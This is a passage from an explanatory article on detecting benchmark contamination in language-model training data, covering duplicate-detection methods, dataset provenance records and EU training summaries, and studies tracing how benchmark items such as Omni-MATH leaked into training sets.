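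MinHash is also poor at finding a short text inside a long one. If a web page with 10,000 shingles quotes all of a 100-shingle test question, their Jaccard similarity is 0.01, as with the 100-item subset above. But the share of the question's n-grams found on the page, a form of containment, is 100%. So MinHash is suitable for comparing questions with each other, and n-gram matching is better for searching long documents.

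### Equivalent items: embeddings and a judge

All the methods so far depend on shared wording. To find rewordings and translations, researchers use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Its training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

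The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A program computes a vector for every item and finds the training items closest to each test item. A person or a language model then judges these candidates.

The judge is necessary because real matches are rare. T and B form 400 × 500 = 200,000 pairs, of which about 80 are real matches. If a similarity threshold caught all 80 but also flagged one in a thousand of the other pairs, it would produce about 200 false positives, and fewer than 30% of the flagged pairs would be real matches. The judge would have to read only those 280 or so flagged pairs.

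In Spiesberger and colleagues' search for duplicates of programming problems, almost no candidate pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.35 were real duplicates, while 60% to 85% of those above 0.8 were. No single threshold separates duplicates from non-duplicates, and the right threshold depends on the embedding model.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two open models, describes a full system of this kind. The system cuts texts into overlapping 512-byte windows, so that a question buried in a long document can still match, and uses the highest cosine similarity between any two windows. A test question and training sample go to the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, if this similarity is at least 0.75 or if at least half of the question's n-grams occur in the sample. The judge chooses one of six labels, from direct copy to no contamination, and rates how unfair an advantage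 the training sample would give. One label covers questions that differ only in surface details or numbers, so the system can treat a changed-number item as contamination if the judge considers it serious enough.

Yoneda and colleagues' SoftMatcha 2 is a compromise between n-grams and embeddings. It searches for 10-token runs but allows similar words to be substituted and small insertions and deletions to be made. It can search 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. Because it works word by word, it can't match "U.S." with "United States", so it probably misses thorough rewordings.

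### How often the detectors are wrong

Xin tested eight rules on 16 mathematics training sets and six benchmarks. Two reviewers, who couldn't see the detectors' scores, independently labelled 594 pairs of training and test questions. The pairs formed two groups with no datasets or test questions in common. In the table, precision is the share of flagged pairs that were real matches, and recall is the share of real matches that the rule flagged. The wording rule combines exact matching, 13-grams and MinHash, and the cosine rules add embeddings to it.

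| Rule | Precision, first group | Precision, second group | Recall, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Wording | 18% | 70% | 30% |
| Wording or cosine ≥ 0.80 | 5% | 16% | 99% |
| Wording or cosine ≥ 0.90 | 22% | 67% | 88% |
| Wording or cosine ≥ 0.95 | 21% | 82% | 63% |
| Exact matching plus a model judge | 95% | 98% | 98% |

The judge is clearly the best option here. Its precision is also similar in both groups, whereas a cosine threshold of 0.90 looks tolerable in one and useless in the other. But recall counts only matches that at least one search method proposed, so these figures leave out any rewording that all of them missed.

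Xin also checked 80 training items against every test question they had been paired with. A cosine threshold of 0.80 would have removed 59 of the items, and 52 of those removals would have been mistakes. The mistakes can include questions with the same template but different numbers, so the error rate would be lower for anyone who counts such questions as contamination. These decisions are hard for people too, and the two reviewers initially disagreed on about one in ten of the 594 pairs.

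Yoneda and colleagues' results show how much the definition matters. They searched a web corpus for 2,564 test questions from seven benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 338, and SoftMatcha 2 added 36, which the researchers inspected by hand. They judged 18 to be the same question with small differences, such as an added comma, 11 to be the same question with different numbers, and seven to be false alarms. Counting both kinds of match gives a precision of 29/36, or 81%. Xin's rule would exclude the questions with different numbers, giving 18/36, or 50%. One of those 11 was a MATH problem about two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11. The corpus had the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by a worked solution, which seems like a good reason to count it.

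NVIDIA's developers tested their system on artificial data, which they made by changing every question in two benchmarks in 13 ways and at four strengths. The changes included paraphrase, translation and abstraction (making the problem more general). With thresholds strict enough to avoid any false alarms, n-grams found about a quarter of the altered questions and embeddings about half. The judge found most of them, with one false alarm among 12,763 unrelated questions. The system found nearly all the paraphrases, but relied almost entirely on the judge to find translations. Most of the questions it missed had large parts cut out or were so abstract that the original was hard to identify.

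The false-alarm rate in that test is probably lower than it would be on real training sets. The unrelated questions in the test came from other benchmarks in the same field, but real training sets also contain many questions built on the same template as a test question, and those pairs are the hard ones to judge.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for equivalents of problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site, and MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python tasks. They then tested older decontamination methods from published model reports on the confirmed pairs. The best single method, a search for shared 50-character runs, caught 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All methods together caught 10.9% and 0.6%.

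These figures are so low partly because the definition of a duplicate is broad. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements and shared only the algorithm, so comparing their wording could not be expected to reveal the match. Olmo 3's developers had also removed matches from the data beforehand, so some of the easy cases were probably gone. But 15% of the CodeForces pairs were almost word for word the same, which is more than all the methods together caught, so the methods must have missed some near-copies too.

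On 190 human-labeled pairs, the judge in this study recognized at least 96% of the equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. It did worse when the test problem was a special case of the training problem, missing 30% of these pairs for CodeForces and 17% for MBPP.

### Items that share only a source

No method that compares texts can detect the fourth level, because the origin of a question isn't part of its text. Suppose a competition paper has one question about triangles and another about prime numbers. They share a source, but their wording and meaning differ, so even a perfect judge would correctly call them different questions. Questions from separate sources can also match, as with the two teachers who independently wrote the same question.

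Benchmark A took 500 of Archive S's 1,000 questions. Suppose someone now makes a training set from 400 of the other 500. If S has no internal duplicates, every method in this section should find no overlap between the training set and A, and that result would be right at the first three levels. But the two datasets would still be siblings, with similar topics and perhaps the same flaws.

Sometimes the training data contains the document a question was based on but not the question itself. *Excess Separability* treats this as a separate kind of contamination. For reading-comprehension tests, *Infini-gram mini* searches for the passage instead of the question. A match shows that the passage was in the training data, but not whether the question was.

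Knowing a dataset's source can also show where to search for overlap. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of 450 logic questions in a test shared a 13-gram with the training data because both came from the same pool, ProofWriter. The original script had checked the other sources for contamination but skipped ProofWriter on the assumption that it was only for evaluation. The researchers later drew a larger test from the pool and removed 782 contaminated questions. The remaining 544 passed the 13-gram check, but only a record of their origin can show that they still come from the same pool as the training questions.

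## How dataset ancestry is documented

The best time to record an item's source is when someone copies or rewrites the item, because that person knows where it came from. Otherwise, other people have to recover the link later from papers and matching texts, and sometimes they can't. With a good record, a program can find the items that two datasets share without comparing their wording.

### What a sufficient record contains

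A record of Benchmark B from the worked example could look like this, with invented version numbers, identifiers and licences:

| Field | Entry for Benchmark B |
|---|---|
| Source and version | Benchmark A, version 1.0, with a checksum (a hash of the whole file) |
| Operation | two annotators reworded the questions and kept the reference answers |
| Share of items taken | 200 of A's 500 items, which make up 40% of B; the other 300 are new |
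| Split | test (A has no training questions) |
| Item identifiers | B-001 from A-017, originally S-0342; B-002 from A-044, originally S-0871; and so on |
| Licence | A allows reuse with attribution, and so does B |
| Removals | none so far; B's makers will add the date and reason for each one |

The version matters because datasets change. If B was built from version 1.0 of A, and A's makers correct a wrong answer in version 1.1, B will still contain the error. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu et al., 2026), a survey of research on where language models' data comes from, also warns that earlier versions of a source may become unavailable. The split matters because the same operation can be harmless on one split and harmful on another. OLMo 2's developers made training data by changing the numbers in problems from GSM8K's training set. If they had used the test set, they would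 have contaminated the benchmark.

Item identifiers are the most useful part of the record. If the makers of training set T also list the Archive S identifier of each of their 400 questions, a program can compare the two lists and find the roughly 80 questions in T that have reworded versions in B. The identifiers would also show a shared source even if no questions overlapped. If the owners of S withdraw a question, B's makers can quickly check whether B contains a version of it.

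### From questionnaires to metadata

Early documentation schemes were questionnaires that a dataset's makers answered in prose. *Croissant* (2024) names two as forerunners, Datasheets (Gebru and colleagues, 2021) and Data Cards (Pushkarna and colleagues, 2022). In a datasheet, the makers state whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set and, if so, how they drew the sample. Data Cards have sections on provenance and data transformations. Either could hold everything in the table above. But makers may also answer with one vague sentence, and a program can't reliably follow a chain of prose answers from one dataset to the next.

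W3C's PROV standard makes such chains readable by software. It has three basic categories: entities (things), activities (processes) and agents (the people or programs responsible). In the worked example, A and B are entities, the rewording is an activity and the two annotators are agents. Three standard relations connect them:

- B *wasDerivedFrom* A.
- B *wasGeneratedBy* the rewording.
- B *wasAttributedTo* the annotators.

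PROV has no term for a split or for the share of items taken, so the first relation holds whether B took one question from A or all 500.

Croissant, a metadata format from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a machine-learning dataset in enough detail for software to load it. Version 1.1, published in January 2026, recommends PROV for recording ancestry. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) gives the example of ImageNet-C, a dataset of deliberately degraded images. The sample record for ImageNet-C includes a *wasDerivedFrom* link to ImageNet and an activity called "Corruption Transformation", but no version or split of ImageNet.

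Croissant 1.1 also lets makers record ancestry in much finer detail, by attaching PROV relations to a single file, column or value. In one example from the specification, an extra column identifies the person who labelled each image. B's makers could similarly add a column with the identifier of each item's source in A, and declare that the column means *wasDerivedFrom*. Readers could then find the share of items taken by counting rows.

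Recording a dataset's ancestry in Croissant is optional. The fields that MLCommons requires include a name, licence, creator and publication date, but no source dataset. The specification also lets whoever uses the file decide how to interpret the PROV terms, so a program can load a Croissant dataset correctly while ignoring its ancestry.

Croissant is widespread. MLCommons (2026) counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata when it announced version 1.1, and ODI, a British data institute, puts the number on Hugging Face alone at over 800,000. These counts are weak evidence of documented ancestry, though. The main hosting platforms generate Croissant files automatically, and according to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, they fill in only the core fields, so someone has to add the sources by hand.

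For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS began requiring authors who submit a dataset to list its sources under *wasDerivedFrom* and describe collection, cleaning and annotation under *wasGeneratedBy*. If a language model wrote the items, they must also point to the seed data. Omissions can be grounds for rejection. The track's chairs, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), announced the rule in May in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* and said they would flag incomplete submissions during review.

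The rule is an advance, but it falls well short of the record for B. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for authors, requires only a stable web address for each "parent" dataset. The parent's name, publisher and licence are optional, and there are no separate fields for the version, split, share or item identifiers. B's makers could comply with a link to A and a sentence about rewording. To learn that A came from Archive S, a reader would have to follow the link and look for a record for A, which might not exist.

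Each dataset on Hugging Face can have a card, a text file with a block of structured metadata at the top. The sample block in Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* has fields for language, tags, licence and type of task, but none for sources. The documentation of projspec, a third-party software library, does list a `source_datasets` field that cards may contain, but a maker who only copies the sample block will leave it out.

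### The European Union's training summaries

The schemes so far describe datasets, whereas the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the models' training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning.

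Providers must name a publicly available dataset only if it is "large", meaning it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind (text, for example) that they used. They can describe the rest in general terms. If a provider trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. Training set T, with 400 questions of perhaps 100 tokens each, has 40,000 tokens, so it would have to be more than seven million times larger before the provider had to name it. Real collections of mathematics or coding problems, which are the datasets most likely to share questions with a benchmark, are much bigger than T, but many would still fall far below the threshold.

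The template has no field for the ancestors of the datasets a provider names. A filtered version of a collection also counts as the same dataset. A provider that used only part of a large public dataset must describe in general terms how it selected that part, but it needn't identify the items.

The European Commission chose this level of detail deliberately, because the Act protects trade secrets and requires a summary that is comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed. The template therefore keeps confidential the exact mix of sources and exactly how providers curate their data. Its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, and a list of large datasets and frequently crawled websites is more useful for that than for tracing benchmark questions. Orr (2026) argues more broadly, in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, that such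 laws leave the practices, standards and rationales behind AI systems hidden. A lineage graph built from such disclosures would show datasets as nodes but lack the operations on the edges between them.

Fine-tuned models leave a further gap, because a company that fine-tunes an existing model has to summarize only the data it added and name the original model. Bielik, a Polish model, is a fine-tuned version of a model from the French company Mistral. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found a summary for Bielik but none from Mistral (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Readers could learn what data Bielik's developers had added, but not what the Mistral model had been trained on. The missing summary may be legal, since providers have until August 2027 to document models released before August 2025.

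### How MTEB uses ancestry records

MTEB is a large collection of tests for embedding models. According to MTEB's *Tasks*, each task combines a dataset with instructions for running and scoring a model on it, and has metadata such as the licence and the annotators. For example, MTEB lists ArguAna-NL as a Dutch translation of ArguAna, which tests whether a model can find the best counterargument to an argument. The metadata for ArguAna-NL gives its annotations as "derived" and its samples as "machine-translated and verified". By default, MTEB's task-selection software leaves out superseded tasks.

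MTEB marks tasks as adapted from others, and it reports what share of a benchmark's tasks a model has not trained on. In its simplest form, the calculation has three steps:

1. Take the list of datasets on which the developers say they trained the model.
2. Add the tasks that the ancestry records link to those datasets, such as translations.
3. Count the benchmark's tasks that are not on the extended list, and divide by the total number of tasks.

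Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, one of them ArguAna-NL, and a model's developers trained it on the English ArguAna and on one other task in the benchmark. If we compared only dataset names, the model would seem untrained on nine of the ten tasks, or 90%. The link between the two versions of ArguAna lowers this to 80%. Using the link is clearly better than comparing names alone, and it takes almost no work once someone has recorded it.

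The accuracy of the result depends on the developers' list and the recorded links. The calculation also counts each dataset as either entirely trained on or entirely unseen. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, A and B, and a model was trained on T. If nobody has recorded that T and A both come from Archive S, the program will report that 100% of the benchmark is unseen. If someone has recorded all the links and the program follows them through S, it will count both tasks as trained on and report 0%. T actually contains about 200 of A's questions and the originals of about 80 of B's, so the model hasn't seen about 720 of the 1,000 items, or 72%, a figure that can only be calculated from item-level records.

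A count of tasks also misses benchmark questions that reached a model through a web crawl, since developers list datasets but not the individual pages in them. *MMTEB* (2025) presents a multilingual expansion of the collection and introduces a "zero-shot" English benchmark, meaning one for models that haven't trained on its tasks. This benchmark uses only 2% of the documents in the full-scale version and ranks models similarly. Checking whether a model is zero-shot on it still depends on what the model's developers disclose.

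### How complete the records are

Audits of dataset documentation have mostly concentrated on licences. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of AI training data, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It found licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50% on popular hosting sites. Records of how people made the datasets were probably no better, since a licence is simpler to record.

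Authors seem more likely to fill in metadata fields when they are compulsory. NeurIPS first required Croissant metadata in 2025, for a track that received 1,995 submissions. The licence was missing from 11.9% of initial submissions, the description from 4.9% and the web address from 3.5%. Hardly any authors filled in the Responsible AI fields, which were still optional. This suggests that a voluntary source field will stay mostly empty, and it explains why the conference changed its rule for 2026. The comparison between compulsory and optional fields isn't entirely fair, though, since a licence takes seconds to enter and an account of annotation takes much longer.

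The European summaries got off to a slow start. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for them in January 2026, more than five months after the duty to publish took effect, and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four summaries from smaller providers, plus a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template without claiming to follow it. They scored all five on up to 242 points, checking for example whether an answer was complete and clear. These are the transparency scores:

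| Model | Whole document | Section on public datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.9% | 100% |
| Bielik v3 11B | 88.0% | 86.9% |
| Bria 3.2 | 87.0% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 82.5% | 96.1% |
| Phi-4 | 33.3% | 3.7% |

A high score means that a provider answered the template well, which can be easy. The template requires very little information about licensed data, and Bria's developers report training only on such data, so their 100% score doesn't reveal any ancestry. Bielik lost points because its list of public sources referred readers to separate papers.

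Providers now have a stronger reason to comply. The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The figures from NeurIPS and the EU mainly show whether people filled in the fields, and a completed source field can still be wrong. MATH's dataset card gives competitions as the source, although Art of Problem Solving says its own staff wrote the solutions. Even an accurate source field can fail to reveal an overlap. An accurate list of sources for the training set that inherited part of Omni-MATH wouldn't have mentioned the benchmark. The literature on the subject is also hard to survey, as the 95 publications that Hohensinner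 and colleagues collected cover watermarking, bias and privacy as well as the origins of data.

### Should item-level records be mandatory?

Item-level records are easy to check, which is the strongest practical argument for them. A reviewer can check very little if a paper only says "we adapted questions from several public sources", but with a list of 200 links, the reviewer can open 50 and compare the questions. If 10% of the links were wrong, the chance of finding no error in a random 50 would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This check wouldn't find sources that the dataset's makers left out entirely, and it only helps if someone does it. In the 2025 NeurIPS survey, 11% of the 155 reviewers who responded said they hadn't inspected the datasets directly.

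Recording the origin of each item should take little work for new datasets, because a program that copies or rewrites an item already has the original's identifier and only needs to save it. BenchHub already does something similar at the level of source datasets, and the safety benchmark JailbreakBench has a source field for every item. The extra storage is manageable even for huge collections. FineWeb, a web corpus, has about 15 trillion tokens and takes up 44 terabytes, according to Hohensinner and colleagues. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per document, that is 15 billion documents, and a 100-byte identifier for each would add 1.5 terabytes, or about 3%. Reconstructing the links for old datasets takes much more work, so a rule requiring them should probably apply only to new ones. No rule could cover items that a language model reproduces from its training data without its users' knowledge.

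Secrecy is a better objection to listing sources, but it applies mainly to companies' private training data. The makers of a public dataset have already revealed its contents, so listing its sources reveals little more. For private data, a company could in principle show its records to a regulator without publishing them. The AI Office's current role doesn't include reviewing such records, since the European Commission's notice rules out checking individual works.

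The most serious problem is that a record can reveal test answers. Suppose benchmark B's makers keep its reference answers secret. If they publish that B-001 is a rewording of A-017, anyone can look up the answer in dataset A. Leaving the text out of the record doesn't help, because the identifier is enough to find it. Hashing the answers doesn't help much either, because if a question has four options, anyone can hash all four and see which one matches.

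B's makers could instead publish only the dataset-level fact that 200 of B's items are rewordings of items in A, and deposit the identifiers with the conference until they retire the test. Developers who want to keep B out of their training data would then have to remove everything that came from A. For T, they would drop about 200 questions, though only about 80 have a counterpart in B. Keeping the test usable seems worth the loss of 120 extra training questions. If a benchmark and its answers are already public, the release should include the full list because there is nothing left to protect.

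## Reconstructing ancestry that was not documented

Few existing datasets come with item-level records, so researchers have to reconstruct their ancestry afterwards. They can read what the makers wrote about each dataset or compare the items themselves. Two studies from 2026 did this on a large scale, one with each method. Both looked at post-training data, which developers use to train a language model further after its initial training on web text.

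### Reading the documents

In *Tracing the Roots*, Li and colleagues had a group of language-model agents read the documentation. Their program keeps a queue of datasets on Hugging Face and works backwards from each one to its sources, in four steps:

1. Check that the dataset exists and that the program hasn't processed it already, then find its release date. If the Hugging Face page and the dataset's paper give different dates, use the earlier one.
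2. Collect the documentation. One agent searches the dataset's README file for links to papers, blog posts and code repositories, and other agents fetch them and strip out irrelevant parts.
3. Identify the sources. Several agents read the collected text and list the datasets that the makers actually used.
4. Merge the results. Another agent removes duplicates, matches informal names to Hugging Face identifiers and deletes doubtful links. The remaining sources join the queue.

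The search stops at datasets without identifiable sources and at those released before 2020.

Each link has an evidence record, which for training set T would include the sentence in the documentation that mentions Archive S. The record also gives the type of relation, one of five that range from copying items unchanged to using them as seeds for new ones. When the documentation only describes a dataset as "based on" another, the agent guesses the type from context or falls back on "direct inclusion", the label for copying. This default is unfortunate because vague documentation can then lead to the strongest claim about what a dataset inherited.

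The program also deletes any link whose source is newer than the dataset supposedly made from it. This check takes almost no effort and will catch some of the agents' mistakes, but it needs correct dates. Li and colleagues date the web corpus FineWeb to September 2021, although it came out in 2024. With that date, the program would delete a true link to FineWeb from a 2023 source and keep a false link from FineWeb to a 2022 dataset.

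Human experts review the links in which the agents have low confidence, so they may never see a wrong link that the agents were confident about. Li and colleagues don't report what share of their links are correct or how many real links the agents missed.

### A graph of 430 datasets

Tracing the 83 starting datasets produced a graph of 430 datasets connected by 971 links. Mathematics datasets form longer chains than general-purpose ones and reuse the same few ancestors more often. MATH is a direct source of 19 other datasets and GSM8K of 14, while FLAN, the most reused general-purpose dataset, is a source of seven. About 68% of the general-purpose datasets have no identifiable source, compared with 38% of the mathematics ones. New mathematics data is therefore more likely than new general-purpose data to rework old problems.

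The contrast in average depth, 2.92 against 1.05, depends on how one counts. *OpenDataArena*, the forerunner of this work, published in December 2025 by a team at the same laboratory, used the same four steps to expand 70 leading datasets into a graph of 411 datasets and 941 links. Its average depths are nearly the same, at 5.18 for mathematics and 4.83 for general data. One likely reason is that it drew a separate graph for each field and included ancestors from every other field. The mathematics graph has 378 datasets and the general one 352. If both are parts of the full graph of 411, they must share at least 378 + 352 − 411 = 319 datasets, so similar depths are not surprising.

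A lineage graph can also show that a dataset includes the same source twice. The instruction dataset open-instruct-v1 includes both an older collection, self_instruct, and Alpaca, which the graph traces back to self_instruct. When Li and colleagues compared complete examples (instruction, input and output), they found that 46.48% of open-instruct-v1 was redundant. Fast-Math-R1-SFT, which combines a dataset with another that already contained it, had a redundancy of 5.30%. Seventeen of the 83 starting datasets had a redundancy above 1%. Anyone who trains on such data gives extra weight to the repeated examples, probably without meaning to.

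### How Omni-MATH reached Caco-1.3M

Caco-1.3M, a collection of worked solutions, is the training set mentioned earlier that contains 37.95% of Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad problems. This is inherited contamination, meaning that the benchmark items reached the training set through an ancestor. The makers of two other training sets, DeepScaleR-Preview and Big-Math-RL-Verified, included Omni-MATH directly. Li and colleagues searched for exact copies and found 3,502 of the benchmark's 4,406 items (79.48%) in the first and 2,554 (57.97%) in the second. Caco's makers then used both as sources, and 1,672 Omni-MATH items ended up in Caco.

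Those 1,672 items are only about 0.13% of Caco, so a random sample of 500 examples would have roughly an even chance of containing no Omni-MATH problems. Seven of Caco's eight authors also worked on *Tracing the Roots*, so they may well have discovered the overlap by tracing their own dataset.

Other benchmarks spread in the same way. This table gives the share of each benchmark that Li and colleagues found at successive steps:

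| Benchmark | Added directly to | Inherited by | Inherited next by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA | Open-Platypus, 71% | OpenHermes-2.5, 62% | AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, 46% |
| Omni-MATH | Big-Math-RL-Verified, 58% | AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, 29% | |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | DeepCoder-Preview, 88% | AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, 45% | |

The share falls at every step, presumably because each dataset's makers drop or rewrite some items. These figures count only exact copies, so the true shares may be higher.

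AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled contains parts of all three benchmarks and is one of the most successful training sets on *OpenDataArena*'s leaderboard. The leaderboard ranks training sets by fine-tuning the same base model on each and testing the resulting models. AM-Thinking came first in mathematics for two base models and raised the average score of one, Qwen2.5-7B, by 37.7 points. Omni-MATH is one of the nine mathematics tests. Memorizing 29% of its items could add at most 29 points to that test, or about 3 points to a simple average of the nine. That is far too little to explain the gain, but it could change the order of training sets with similar scores.

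A path in the graph may carry no items at all, as with the hypothetical benchmark C. One path runs from Omni-MATH through DeepScaleR-Preview to LIMO, another training set, and a longer one runs from TheoremQA to DeepMath-103K, but neither LIMO nor DeepMath-103K is on the list of datasets with leaked items. Their makers may have used other parts of the sources, or the items may have changed too much for an exact match to find them.

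Li and colleagues also used the graph to build a new training set of 570,000 instructions. To avoid repeated material, they drew only on 31 datasets with no identified source. One is HARP, which the other study from 2026 treats as a benchmark. Another is a collection of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, and the 2024 problems are commonly used as a test. They describe no step for removing test items. Using original sources prevents inherited contamination, but it can still put test items in the training set when a source is itself used as a test.

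### Matching the contents

Huang, Liu and colleagues compared the items themselves. Their system, ATLAS, traces datasets for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a training method in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards it for correct final answers. They collected 13 such datasets and five older collections on which many of them draw. After looking at 30 to 50 examples from each dataset by hand, they converted everything to a common format of questions and answers. The tracing then has three stages:

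1. ATLAS goes through the datasets in order of release and hashes every question. It opens an entry for each new hash and adds later copies to the existing entry, so the earliest dataset gets the credit.
2. For questions that remain untraced, an embedding search proposes similar questions, and a person decides case by case whether they match.
3. If more than 1% are still untraced, the researchers study their format and subject for clues to a missing source. They add likely candidates to the collection and start again, discarding any candidate that produces no useful matches.

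The worked example shows why the third stage matters. Suppose the collection contains Benchmark A but not Archive S, and A is older than T. Hashing finds about 200 of T's 400 questions in A and credits them to A, although T's makers never used it. The rest are untraced, and they make up far more than 1% of T, so the researchers look for another source and eventually add S. Since S is older than A, the next pass correctly credits all 400 questions to S. But if A had contained 399 of T's questions, the researchers would have stopped after the first pass and recorded A as T's parent when it is actually a sibling.

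Of the 1.45 million questions, 6,093 came from benchmarks and ATLAS couldn't trace another 4,074. The rest came from 20 atomic sources. The two largest, Chinese school problems and a collection of olympiad problems, account for 44% of all the questions, and synthetic sources for another 31%.

Some of these sources are less atomic than the name suggests. DAPO, for example, is itself a training set, but it is credited with 5,294 questions because they appeared nowhere earlier in the collection. Similarly, ATLAS credits 9,877 questions to MATH and none to the Alcumus platform, which wasn't in the collection.

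Huang, Liu and colleagues also compared the RLVR datasets with 14 mathematics benchmarks and counted 36,148 leaked instances, using a similarity threshold of 90%. One of their examples is a puzzle about a game on nine cells. In Big-Math, the problem is to find the maximum number of moves if the game ends with the number 2ⁿ in one cell. The version in the benchmark IMO-AnswerBench sets n = 40 and adds an irrelevant passage about a genie. Putting 40 into the formula from Big-Math gives the benchmark's answer, 200,293,447. The two versions have a similarity of 90.02%, so a slightly stricter threshold would have excluded them. Both come from an older competition problem. Big-Math's makers can't have copied the question from IMO-AnswerBench, because the benchmark came out later.

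It isn't clear how many of the 36,148 instances are real leaks. Xin points out that the study didn't check its threshold against blinded human labels. Xin used a language model to judge doubtful cases and flagged only 1,314 of 1.67 million training items, but that search covered just six benchmarks and left out Omni-MATH. That omission matters because Li and colleagues found more than 10,000 exact copies of Omni-MATH items across the training sets DeepScaleR, Big-Math and Skywork-OR1, all of which are in the ATLAS collection. A large part of the ATLAS count is therefore probably correct.

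### Does removing the leaked items lower scores?

If leaked items inflate scores, a model trained without them should do worse on the affected tests. Huang, Liu and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, on DeepScaleR and on DAPO, once with the leaked items and once without them. The table gives scores in percent before and after the removal. The average covers seven mathematics tests and excludes MATH-500, which the researchers used to choose the best version of each model during training.

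| Model and training set | Average | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, DeepScaleR | 14.1 → 14.7 | 6.3 → 6.3 | 4.3 → 7.6 | 58.7 → 58.1 |
| 1.7B, DAPO | 14.6 → 15.0 | 5.3 → 7.0 | 5.0 → 5.9 | 59.7 → 58.5 |
| 8B, DeepScaleR | 24.4 → 26.1 | 16.9 → 23.4 | 14.2 → 17.1 | 73.0 → 75.9 |
| 8B, DAPO | 29.4 → 29.6 | 28.1 → 28.4 | 21.7 → 22.7 | 79.4 → 77.7 |

All four averages went up. Huang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the leaked items may be noisy or hard to learn from. The increase is reassuring for someone preparing training data, since removing the leaks apparently did no harm, but it is much weaker evidence on whether leaks inflate scores.

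Most of the differences are small, and the study reports no repeated training runs. The 8B model trained on decontaminated DAPO averages 29.6 in one table and 29.3 in another, which gives an idea of the noise. Its average with the leaks, 29.4, falls between the two, so the gain for DAPO can't be distinguished from zero.

More than half of the larger gain in average score, for the 8B model on DeepScaleR, comes from AIME 2024. The model's score on that test rose by 6.5 points, equivalent to about two of its 30 problems. Lucky answers are an unlikely explanation because the researchers averaged 32 attempts at each problem. With 960 answers per model, the standard error of the difference is at most about 1.8 points. But that calculation leaves out variation between training runs, and a second run on the same data could produce a model with a noticeably different score. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025)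 report in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that random seeds and decoding settings alone can move AIME scores by 3 to 5 points.

AIME 2025 is useful as a rough control. DeepScaleR came out in February 2025, the same month as the competition, so it is very unlikely to contain many of the problems. Removing the leaks from DeepScaleR still raised the AIME 2025 score by about 3 points for both models, and memorization of AIME 2025 can't explain that. The removal also changed the mix of training problems, since Omni-MATH items alone made up almost 9% of DeepScaleR. That change may have helped, or the increases may be noise.

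Omni-MATH contributed thousands of the leaked items but isn't one of the tests, so the experiment also can't show whether those items inflated scores on Omni-MATH itself. MATH-500 scores fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points in three of the four comparisons, as one would expect if leaks had inflated them, but those drops could easily be chance.

### Base models that had already seen the tests

Even the decontaminated runs started from models that had probably been trained on some of the test problems. Tu and colleagues gave the 8B base model the first 60% of each problem and checked whether it could complete the rest word for word. It did so for 52.5% of the problems in AMC23 (another of the seven tests), 33% in AIME 2024 and 29.6% in MATH-500, but for none in AIME 2025.

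A positive result from this method is fairly trustworthy. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tried it on seven models with recent AIME problems, most of which the models could not have seen. Given 40% or 60% of a problem, the models never completed it exactly. Given 80%, they completed 8.6% of the problems, often because only a stock phrase such as "Find m+n" was left. A negative result is weaker evidence, because Anand found almost no sign of memorization in models built on a base that had clearly memorized MATH-500. The zero for AIME 2025 therefore doesn't prove that Qwen3 never saw those problems.

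The retraining test therefore compares a model that was exposed to many test problems twice with one that was exposed to them once. If the first exposure caused most of the inflation, both models would have inflated scores that differed little.

Reinforcement learning can also bring out what a model has already memorized, even if the new training data is clean. Other researchers had reported that the older Qwen2.5 models improved on popular benchmarks even with random or incorrect rewards. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute such results to contamination, because on newly made problems only correct rewards led to steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B can retrieve memorized answers too, although training with incorrect rewards brought them out less than in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

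Testing the finished model for contamination may not help either. In an experiment from *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers deliberately contaminated a small model by fine-tuning. A detection method then scored 91% at detecting the contamination, where 50% is guessing. After 280 steps of reinforcement learning, the detection score was close to 50%, while the model's performance had improved.

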